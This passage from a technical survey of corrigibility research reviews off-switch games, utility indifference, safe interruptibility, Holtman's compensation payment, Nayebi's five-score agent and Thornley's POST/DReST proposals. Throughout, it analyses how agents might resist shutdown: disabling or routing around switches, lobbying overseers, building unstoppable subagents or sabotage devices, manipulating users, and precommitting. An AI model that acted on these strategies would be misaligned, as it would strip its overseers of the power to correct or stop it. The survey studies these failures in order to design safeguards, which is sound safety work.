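Neth's point matters more when the person can make mistakes. A robot that judged each option by its worst outcome would switch itself off because the person might approve a bad action. Switching itself off would not be deference, but it would pose little danger. His point also matters if the off switch only sends a request, which the robot must interpret before deciding whether to obey.

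One of Neth's referees suggested that designers could avoid building agents that follow the alternative decision theories. Neth replied that many people are sensitive to risk and may want AI agents to be sensitive to it too, so ruling this out would be a significant drawback. But designers can't rule out an agent's doubts about its own updating in the same way.

### Being uncertain about the wrong thing

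Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about utility as a solution in 2015. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it, if necessary, by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist any attempt to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about which drug to use, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

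*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that somebody typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's reward function, in which case the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

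Both of those numbers are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, so the average is negative however well the person plays. An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by carrying on.

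Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down when ordered to. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the recommendation, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route on which nobody can switch it off, the faulty version takes that route. A simple form of Armstrong's correction prevents this only if the detour leaves the robot worse off. The robot still takes a detour that brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the parts of its shutdown mechanism.

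Milli and colleagues suggested a partial remedy in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether it could have predicted each one. If its predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey objects that the test can miss a fault in how the robot represents its own actions. If the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name, it will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever.

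These examples don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. But they limit the guarantee's usefulness more than the examples about human error do, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have got something wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover those cases. Carey concludes that designers should use a small module with verified code that can override the rest of the system, and give the system no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could quite feasibly be described within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but doesn't provide one.

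Training could leave a system confident in a wrong idea of what people want, even though nobody writes its goals by hand. The guarantee would apply only if the system assigned non-negligible probability to something close to what they actually want.

### Learning without deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Fully updated deference* that a capable agent will have other ways to learn. It could avoid being shut down, study people until it knows what they want, and then pursue that by itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

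Suppose that the person in the worked example errs 10 percent of the time, so deferring is worth 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. The robot could instead disable the switch and study the person until it errs only 1 percent of the time. If the time spent studying reduces the value by 0.2, this option is worth 6 − 0.08 − 0.2 = 5.72. The robot now bypasses the person, even though a 10 percent error rate is well below the earlier limit of 25 percent. With these numbers, it defers only if the person errs less than 3.5 percent of the time.

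The agent defers because it thinks that people's behaviour reflects what is really valuable, which means it can learn what is valuable by watching them. This conflicts with the obvious proposal of making it believe that it can't learn any more by observation. We could instead make it believe that human behaviour is ambiguous, so that what people do is fairly good according to every goal it still considers possible, but then it can probably find a compromise that is even better according to all of them. For example, if it thinks that the true goal is either paperclips or staples, it may expect a universe with half of each to be better than anything people would do.

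Defenders of the approach can say that an agent that has learned what people want no longer needs supervision. Carey and Everitt describe a similar idea. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that would make people better off, even if nobody tells it to. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, so the user is not in control. The user is still safe from harm, and the chatbot counts as shutdown aligned, because it has worked out the user's values and shuts down at the right times.

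Yudkowsky answers that the reply depends on knowing how to give an agent initial beliefs that would lead it, after enough evidence, to the right values. If we knew that, alignment would be largely solved and we could let the agent run. Since we don't, a fully informed agent will probably end up with somewhat wrong values, and it will resist correction just as an agent with a fixed goal would. It would also resist attempts to change how it learns. We want an agent that expects its conclusions to be wrong when people try to stop it, even after it has taken their attempt into account. Nobody had formalised such an agent when he wrote.

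The theorem also holds despite this objection, because it assumes the robot has no other way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. But the objection refutes the stronger claim that uncertainty about human preferences is enough to keep an agent deferring as it becomes more capable. It applies less to a weak agent, or one that must decide quickly, because asking may then be the easiest way to learn. The guarantee would cover a capable trained system only if its supervisors remained a better source of information than its own investigations.

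### The goal that the guarantee starts from

All of these arguments assume an agent that already wants to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are. Later versions of the game keep this assumption but give more realistic accounts of what the robot would have to learn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in Wängberg's version never learns the person's preferences, and instead derives the robot's uncertainty from the task of learning from preferences that the person communicates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the shutdown instruction part of each option that the person ranks. It also allows for options that people can't compare, and for values that no amount of some other value can outweigh.

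It is unclear whether any trained system has this aim. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. A system's behaviour may not settle the question either. An assistant that asks before deleting files acts like the robot in the game, but it may only have learned that users like to be asked. If so, the theorem gives us no reason to expect it to ask, or to accept the answer, in situations unlike its training.

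## Guarantees built into the objective or the learning rule

In the off-switch game, the agent defers only if its own objective gives it a reason to. Other researchers have tried to build in the right behaviour directly, by changing the agent's learning rule or adding terms to its objective. Their guarantees don't require the agent to want what people want, but they rest on other assumptions, and an agent could satisfy any one of them without being what most people would call safe.

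### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A reinforcement learner tries actions and uses the rewards it receives to estimate how much reward each action leads to. If people sometimes stop it, those estimates can become distorted. Suppose the coffee robot can go through the laboratory, where a delivery earns 10, or take the stairs, where it earns 6 because the coffee cools. People in the laboratory turn the robot back half the time. A robot that averages over all its trips, including the interrupted ones, will value the laboratory route at 5 and learn to take the stairs, which avoids the people who would stop it even though nobody rewarded it for avoiding them.

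In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning rule, already has this property. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the robot takes it. In the laboratory the best action is to carry on, so the estimate stays at 10. A related rule called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if people forced it, so its estimate ends up at 5. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update using the action the robot would have chosen itself.

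In the proof, an interruption is a temporary override, and the robot goes on learning afterward. People may interrupt the robot more and more often, as long as it still has enough chances to keep trying every action.

A safely interruptible agent can still break its off switch. It acts as if nobody will interrupt it, so it won't disable the switch to avoid being interrupted, but it has no reason to protect the switch either. If the switch blocks a robot's shortest route to a café, the robot will knock it down to save a few seconds. The model doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because a robot that has shut down learns nothing more. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from repeated experience, and an agent that can plan can work out that shutdown would end its project without ever having been stopped.

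### A payment when somebody presses the button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) applied a correction to agents that plan. In its example, an agent runs a car factory that can build ten cars per step, earning a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay the button press by building one car fewer and lobbying instead.

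In Holtman's simulations, an uncorrected agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. With enough influence, it delayed the button press for all 25 steps of the factory's life. Raising the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2 removed the incentive to lobby. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one, much as we would expect from the 2015 theorems about fixed rewards.

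Holtman's solution is a one-off payment at the moment of the press:

payment = (value of carrying on under the normal reward) − (value of doing as well as possible under the new reward).

If the factory ran forever and the agent had a discount factor of 0.9, petrol cars would be worth 20 per step, or 200 in total, and electric cars would be worth 100 in total. The payment would make up the difference of 100, so the agent would expect 200 whether or not anyone pressed the button.

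This resembles the 2015 correction, but it uses the actual state of the world when somebody presses the button. The 2015 formula used the value of normal work in cases where nobody pressed the button, so the agent could raise that value by building an arm that pressed it after tails. Under Holtman's formula, the arm gains the agent nothing, because after tails normal work is worth 0 and the correction brings the agent's total to exactly 0.

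Holtman also placed the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can change it. Soares and colleagues had assumed that no physical process could change it, and Holtman attributes part of their negative conclusion to this assumption. Suppose his agent replaced itself with a successor that would earn only 60 under the new reward after a press. The compensating reward would stay at 100, because the formula subtracts what a proper successor would earn, so the total would fall from 200 to 160. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the part of its reward function that applies after a press.

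He proved that, under certain conditions, the agent does its normal work until the button is pressed, follows the new reward afterwards, and has an incentive to preserve that new reward as long as there is some chance that the button will be pressed. This correction avoids some of the failures that Soares and colleagues found in theirs, so the 2015 results don't show that corrigibility is impossible.

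### What the payment doesn't protect

The payment protects the agent's reward function but not its equipment. The agent won't give up even one petrol car to save the electric assembly line from destruction. Without the line it would earn nothing after the button is pressed, but the payment would rise from 100 to 200 to compensate. This is the same subagent failure as in 2015. With the payment alone, the agent is indifferent between a second petrol line that obeys a stop signal and one that can't be stopped, so the earlier suspicion that Holtman's agent would build a successor that resists shutdown was partly right.

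To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 in any step where an agent following the new reward couldn't earn a set minimum. In the simulations, the agent then saved the electric line and built the petrol line that stops. However, the new reward counts only finished cars, so a subagent that makes only petrol engines could run forever without lowering the agent's reward. Holtman expects that advanced agents will generally prefer subagents they can redirect, since their own plans may change. This is plausible but isn't part of the proof, and an agent that can stop the engine maker may still have no reason to when people press the button.

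The proofs don't establish that the agent will leave its button alone either. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced that step's output by 1 percent, but pressed or disabled it if either action raised output by 1 percent. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that interfering with it would take a lot of resources. For example, a control centre could regularly send a signed message giving the agent permission to continue, and silence would count as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signature or attack the centre.

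The proofs also assume that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Holtman imagines a weasel that chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does, which would defeat any design. In another of his examples, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own correction. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then started lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it took just over 5,000 cars to make the agent accept. But an agent with too large a penalty might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and anyone could extort a few cars from it with a barely credible threat.

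Another assumption is that the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent has. Holtman couldn't finish the proof without this assumption, so he asked what an agent might do if it were false. The agent could build a device that sabotages the electric line whenever it detects an agent running purely on the new reward. The real agent never triggers the device, since its reward function still includes the correction. But the subtracted term in the formula is calculated for an agent that would trigger it, so that term shrinks and the correction grows. In simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier button press. Holtman gives an improved formula that fixes this.

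Even where the proofs apply, an agent can meet every formal requirement and still lobby people for other reasons, as in a case he reports from his later work. His agent also ignores an expected press when it invests. In one run, it spent its last step before the press improving a petrol line that it never used again. That is merely wasteful, but the proofs also assume that the agent's sensors are accurate and that somebody has written a good reward for what happens after the press.

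### What the person has to contribute

An agent could meet all of Holtman's conditions while the person in charge never notices that anything is wrong. Carey and Everitt therefore define control as a property of the agent and the person together.

Their causal model is a chain of five variables. The agent makes a first decision, the person requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent makes a second decision, the system shuts down or doesn't, and the person ends up better or worse off. Separating the second decision from the shutdown allows for an agent that tries to obey but can't, because a program it wrote earlier is still running.

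They call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, keeps the person vigilant and is cautious, the same three properties they used to judge indifference. The agent must obey even a request that arrives unexpectedly. Otherwise, it could have a perfect record of obedience by making sure that nobody ever asked.

Such an agent is guaranteed to leave the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever their information suggests that letting the agent continue is worse than shutting it down, and an obedient agent complies. The agent therefore continues only when, on that information, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So the person expects to do at least as well as if the agent always shut down. Caution means that always shutting down is no worse than the baseline.

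Caution matters because an agent can do harm without ever disobeying anyone. Suppose an agent reorganises a hospital's records so that only it can read them. Letting it run now does the hospital 50 units of harm, and switching it off does 100. A vigilant administrator leaves it on, even though the hospital is worse off than before the agent arrived.

Carey and Everitt also define an agent as non-obstructive if leaving it on would still be at least as good as shutting it down if what people want changed. They proved that an agent is obedient and keeps people vigilant exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks fails this test because, if the user came to care only about being obeyed, leaving it on would be worth −1 and shutting it down would be worth 0.

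The definition still permits some manipulation. In the paper's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. If the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant person has no reason to shut the agent down. An acceptable average outcome can also include a small chance of catastrophe, unless the measure of what is good for the person already accounts for risk.

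The theorem requires the person to be vigilant with certainty. Someone who knows very little can meet this requirement by requesting shutdown whenever they are in doubt, but then the agent won't get much done. With better information, they can make fewer requests, and much of that information will have to come from the agent.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. It produces a shutdown instructable agent whenever one is possible. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could specify this would have much less need for an off switch. They suggest approximations, such as penalising large side effects and having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, but nobody has shown that these approximations are good enough for the theorem to apply.

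### Five objectives in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi tries to avoid writing down everything that is good for people. His agent gets five separate scores:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for permission, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty if the agent expects its action to change whether the off switch works.
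3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well it could achieve various other objectives.
5. The task: a score with fixed upper and lower limits.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are far enough apart that lower priorities can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1, and the task score lies between −10 and 10. If the agent waits, lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at its task, it still gets 100 − 40 − 30 − 10 = 20. If it acts without permission but does everything else perfectly, it gets −100 + 40 + 10 = −50. Waiting therefore always scores at least 70 more than acting without permission. The minimum margin is 30 for telling the truth and 10 for avoiding unnecessary impact.

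Under Nayebi's single-round theorem, every optimal agent of this kind waits for permission, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. It does its task as well as it can within those limits. This holds even if the person makes mistakes, and whatever each side knows. The robot in the off-switch game had no such guarantee, because it deferred only when it expected deferring to be useful.

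The theorem's result holds partly by definition, since the agent receives its largest reward for deferring. Rewarding deference is a legitimate design choice, but the difficulty then lies in making sure the scores measure the right things. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can still leave out something important.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful. Suppose an action is worth −2 to the person, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent asks permission, tells the truth, doesn't interfere with the off switch, and then takes the harmful action. To guarantee a benefit, he has to bring back the assumptions that the person is vigilant and that shutdown is safe.

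Nayebi also shows that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where the agent can permanently replace its reward with a larger constant and the reward treats some catastrophes as good. He presents separate scores as a way around this, but his agent still adds them into one number and maximises it. If the agent could replace that number with a larger constant, the same argument would apply. His theorem about this agent avoids the problem because the agent in the model has no action that changes how it is scored.

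### Small errors over many rounds

Trained systems only approximate their objectives, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of a violation when the agent makes errors. In a single round, this chance is at most

(1/70 + 1/30 + 1/10) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

with the weights above. If both errors are 0.1, the bound is about 7 percent.

The scoring error here is the largest error across all possible situations. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average and much easier to keep small. A system could estimate its scores well on average and still be badly wrong in an unusual situation, such as when somebody is about to switch it off for the first time.

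Over many rounds, the agent might accept a penalty now for later rewards. To rule this out, Nayebi requires every safety margin to be larger than the greatest difference that all later rounds combined could make. With the weights above, a round is worth at most 230, so for a discount factor γ this difference is 460γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the difference is 4,140, far more than the margins of 70, 30 and 10.

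Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if γ is below a limit of at most one third. That limit seems too high, because the condition can't be met unless γ is below 1/9. The fourth weight must be smaller than the three above it, so a round can be worth more than four times the fourth weight, but the margin for low impact can't exceed that weight. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But if the same cap, b, applies in every round, waiting now can gain the agent at most 2b, while later rounds can still make a difference of 2bγ/(1 − γ), which is at least as large once γ reaches one half.

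The bound on errors has the opposite problem. For T rounds, it contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

The factor grows because an impatient agent loses little by misbehaving in a late round, so a nearly optimal plan may include late violations.

| Discount factor | Factor over 10 rounds | Factor over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 billion | about 10^99 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | about 10^30 |
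| 0.9 | 17 | about 339,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 171 |

So the margins require an impatient agent, but the bound is useless for an impatient agent unless its errors are extraordinarily small. When the bound is above 1, the theorem doesn't rule out misbehavior, though the agent won't necessarily misbehave. An agent with no errors would have no violations, but it would still need to satisfy the margins.

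The other parts of the many-round theorem are also weak. Nayebi models gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the agent commits no violations over ten rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the meter has at most about a 96 percent chance of passing 0.9. The net-benefit guarantee requires the worst round to be as good as the best possible round, and it then allows no error.

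Nayebi argues that the remaining challenge is the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five scores accurately. That seems right for a single round, though the problem is large. He proposes tests of factual accuracy for the truthfulness score, but says that the methods for measuring honesty and impact work for chat-length interactions and need richer data for agents that work for hours. For many rounds, better estimates won't be enough without a different bound or design.

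### Aversion to tampering and Thornley's conditions

Nayebi doesn't discuss Thornley's theorems, but it's fairly clear how his design relates to them. His agent maximises a weighted sum, so its preferences are complete and transitive, but it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation because its scores depend on whether it tampers.

Thornley considered this aversion to tampering and doubted it, partly because it might not be strong enough. Because the task score is limited, designers can calculate the most an agent could gain by tampering in a single round and set the weights to make the aversion strong enough. Over many rounds, the aversion may still be too weak, because a patient agent may have much more to gain later.

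He also doubted whether the aversion would cover every method of tampering. Nayebi's switch score covers only what the agent expects to happen to the switch, and the impact score depends on which other objectives the designers included. An agent that, without lying, talks its supervisors out of using the switch might lose no points for it.

Holtman's agent also has complete preferences, but the compensating term is meant to remove its preference about whether anybody presses the button. Under the First Theorem, it then has no reason to prevent or cause a press. A safely interruptible learner doesn't take interruptions into account, so tampering doesn't change the chance of anything it cares about. These agents leave the button alone only because interfering usually has a downside, whereas Nayebi's agent avoids interfering even when it would help with the task.

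### Agents that nobody can certify

Nayebi also asked whether people could check an agent that somebody else has altered. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining for any program whether it eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can do in every case. For any program, someone could build an agent that runs it and disables its own off switch once the program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent will disable its switch would therefore solve the halting problem.

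This rules out only a universal test with no time limit. Researchers can still prove that a particular agent is safe, or restrict themselves to agents simple enough to check. Nayebi claims that testing becomes practical over a limited number of steps, because the examiner can run the agent many times and count the violations. But the test in his proof passes an agent if its estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that disabled its switch in one run out of a hundred would usually pass, even though the definition requires zero chance of a violation.

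### Claims of a solution

In a workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi calls his work "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The claim is limited to that game, and the strongest theorem covers only a single round of it. Holtman wrote that his paper had resolved the major open points from 2015, though he listed attacks on the agent and the safe stopping of subagents as unfinished.

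Other researchers haven't treated the matter as settled. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a later proposal, holds that earlier work hadn't specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with alternatives. It has the agent predict the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up, and rewards it on that basis when it accepts a change. If the predictions are accurate, this should remove the agent's reason to resist, as in Holtman's design. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which is about authority over systems far more capable than people, still calls it an open question whether a system able to resist correction can be made corrigible.

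The table includes the two guarantees from earlier sections for comparison.

| Result | Guarantee | Main assumption | Does any deployed system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference (Soares and colleagues) | The agent obeys the button and won't accept a loss to influence it | Somebody can write a utility function for shutting down | None known |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Deferring is never worse than acting or switching off | The agent wants what the person wants, and the person decides correctly | None known |
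| Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong) | Interruptions don't change what the agent eventually learns | Interruptions are temporary, and the agent keeps trying every action | Q-learning is widely used, but no deployed system is known to meet all the conditions |
| Payment at the press (Holtman) | The agent works normally before a press and follows the new reward afterwards | The agent can always protect its reward function | None known |
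| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | The person is no worse off on average than a neutral baseline | The person always requests shutdown when it is needed | None known |
| Five scores, one round (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*) | The agent waits, tells the truth and preserves the switch | The scores measure the right things, with small errors in every situation | None known |
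| Five scores, many rounds (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*) | A limit on the chance of any violation | The safety margins outweigh all later rewards | None known |

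## Designs that deny a condition of the theorems

A designer can try to avoid an impossibility theorem by building an agent that violates one of its conditions. Thornley's proposal, the most developed attempt to build on the negative results, drops Completeness, which the Second and Third Theorems both require. He proposes training agents that care how well they do within a trajectory of a given length but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead accept that an agent will care about being shut down, and propose making shutdown its goal.

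### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The fact-finder in the earlier example has six short trajectories and six long ones, each yielding from 0 to 5 facts. It satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it prefers 4 facts to 3 when both trajectories are the same length, but has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many facts each yields.

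This is possible only because the agent has preferential gaps, which a small improvement such as a fourth fact needn't close. An agent with complete preferences that was never indifferent between different numbers of facts at the same length could lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long trajectories. A POST-agent lacks a preference in all 36 and still prefers more facts to fewer within each length.

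Lacking a preference here means choosing at random, so trainers can check for POST by watching what the agent picks. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than everything people want, because it is a simple rule that leaves almost all of the agent's other preferences open.

### From random choices to leaving the button alone

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be useless. Thornley replies that a competent agent never has to choose between options with different possible shutdown times, because whatever it does, it will give every time at least a tiny probability. If it gave zero probability to a shutdown at noon, no evidence could change its mind, and it would bet everything against a noon shutdown for no gain. So resisting and allowing shutdown differ only in how likely they make each length of time before shutdown. He calls two lotteries same-length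 if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.

His argument then runs:

1. The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. If it lacks a preference among several prizes, it won't pay to move probability from one to another.
3. So it never pays to change the probabilities of different trajectory-lengths. He calls this Neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown always costs something, and the agent never picks an option when it prefers another that is available. So it never resists.

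Designers could train the first step directly, or derive it from POST with three extra premises. The first premise is that the agent never prefers one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. The second is that its preferences never form a cycle. The third is that if it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one lottery is very likely to turn out better and certain not to turn out worse.

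These premises imply, surprisingly, that an agent can lack a preference between two lotteries even when one seems better. Suppose that an agent earns money for its user and can choose between a certain $3 in a short trajectory and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 in a short trajectory and a one-third chance of $5 in a long one. The agent must have no preference between these options, even though it prefers $3 to $2 in a short trajectory and has no preference between $3 in a short trajectory and $5 in a long one. Thornley shows that preferring the certain $3 in cases like this would create a cycle of preferences through six lotteries.

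The second step is easier to accept. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose the flavour of your free scoop, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Training should also encourage this behaviour, because trainers would correct a coffee robot that wasted its user's money bribing the barista to hand it the left of two identical cups.

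Thornley illustrates the result with an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at step 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of shutdown at step 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has an expected utility of 1.8 and allowing it has 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible time of shutdown, finds that resisting loses a paperclip in every case, and allows shutdown. It could do this even if its goals were terrible, which is what people want from a safeguard against failed alignment.

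### Investing without caring when the work ends

Neutrality on its own doesn't determine whether the agent would do any long-term work. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't apply.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among lotteries confined to a single length, and adds Transitivity and a weak form of Independence. The agent then chooses X over a same-length lottery Y whenever

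Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l),

where each sum runs over the possible lengths. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Here those probabilities are missing, so the agent has no reason to change them. Taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, though it needn't believe anything false.

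The sums weight both trajectory lengths equally, however unlikely an early shutdown is. If the investment paid $1.50, the agent would take the dollar now even if the chance of early shutdown were only 1 percent. Designers can fix this by training the agent to give more weight to gains in longer trajectories. But those weights would stay the same if people began shutting the agent down much more often, so the agent would keep making investments it was unlikely to finish.

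### Where the argument runs out

The last step assumes that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off for at least one length and better off for none. This assumption could fail by accident, for instance if the agent built its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient. Having several separate buttons would address that problem.

The assumption can also fail if the agent would take its own survival as evidence that it is powerful. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that, if it resists and is still running at step 2, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips then instead of 2. Given late shutdown, resisting now yields 10 and allowing yields 3. Neutrality no longer determines whether the agent resists, and under Neutrality+ with equal weights it does, because resisting scores 10 and allowing scores 4. Thornley answers that surviving after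 barely resisting would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would barely resist. In his example, barely resisting raises its chance of surviving step 2 from 0.1 to 0.1001. This answer relies on the agent drawing that particular inference about itself.

His other suggestion is stronger. People can make the agent lose more by resisting shutdown, and even a weak, inconsistent aversion to tampering would help. An ordinary maximiser's aversion has to outweigh everything it could gain by staying on, but a small aversion can be enough for a neutral agent, because staying on longer isn't a gain in itself.

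A problem like that of the 2015 agent, which built an arm to press its own button, also arises here. Suppose the money-making agent will have earned $2 by the end of step 2, and a coin will then be tossed. After tails, it earns nothing more and runs until step 4. After heads, it has an 80 percent chance of being shut down at step 3, and earns another $3 if it isn't. Before the toss, it could build a robot that would cut that 80 percent to 20. Without the robot, the agent's average total given late shutdown is $2.50. With the robot, it is $3.33, because more of the late shutdowns follow heads. Given early shutdown, the total is $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

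If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. With equal weights, it would pay at most about 42 cents. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent won't pay anything to resist, so the danger is commitments made in advance that take few resources. Thornley expects the ones that take the least to be made in the open, since hiding them takes extra resources, and people could then intervene. This seems reasonable for a physical robot, but a capable software agent might be able to commit itself with a few lines of code.

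POST doesn't solve the subagent problem either. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, an agent would still create subagents if doing so looked good enough for every trajectory-length. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably take a new round of training, which people could watch for. This makes the failure less likely, but only because of what is convenient for the agent, whereas the 2015 requirement was that the agent should have a reason to keep its subagents shutdownable.

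### Paying less for repetition

Unlike the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, POST comes with a training method. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times over. In each round it can let the game end on time or do something that makes it last longer, and it collects coins along the way. A coin of value c in round i earns

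λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. Dividing by m means that a long trajectory doesn't pay better just because it has more coins in it. The other factor discourages repetition. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of available lengths, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. With two lengths and λ set to 0.9, an agent that has chosen only long trajectories so far faces these multipliers:

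| Long trajectories so far | Multiplier for another long one | Multiplier for a short one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.69 |

If the agent could remember earlier rounds, it could earn more by following a plan, such as taking all its long trajectories first and then an equal number of short ones. The trainers make every round look the same to the agent, so it can't follow such a plan and does best by choosing at random. Over 32 rounds, an agent that collects everything it can earns about 15.9 if it always picks the long trajectory, and about 32.7 on average if it picks each length half the time.

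The experimenters score agents on two measures. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, relative to the length it chose:

Σ P(l) × (expected coins given l) / (most coins possible given l).

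In one gridworld, a simple maze of square cells, the game ends after two steps unless the agent enters a cell that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game or one worth 4 in the long game. A perfect agent by these measures extends the game half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach in the time available.

### From gridworlds to language models

In the first experiments, Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents in gridworlds learned to be both useful and neutral. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks and tested them on new gridworlds. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. After 100 million steps, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for Neutrality, while agents with the ordinary reward scored close to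 0.

Surprisingly, the DReST agents also scored higher than the ordinary agents for Usefulness on new gridworlds, by 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the gridworlds they had trained on, so DReST seems to have helped the agents generalise. The DReST agents' Usefulness on new gridworlds was still only about 0.74.

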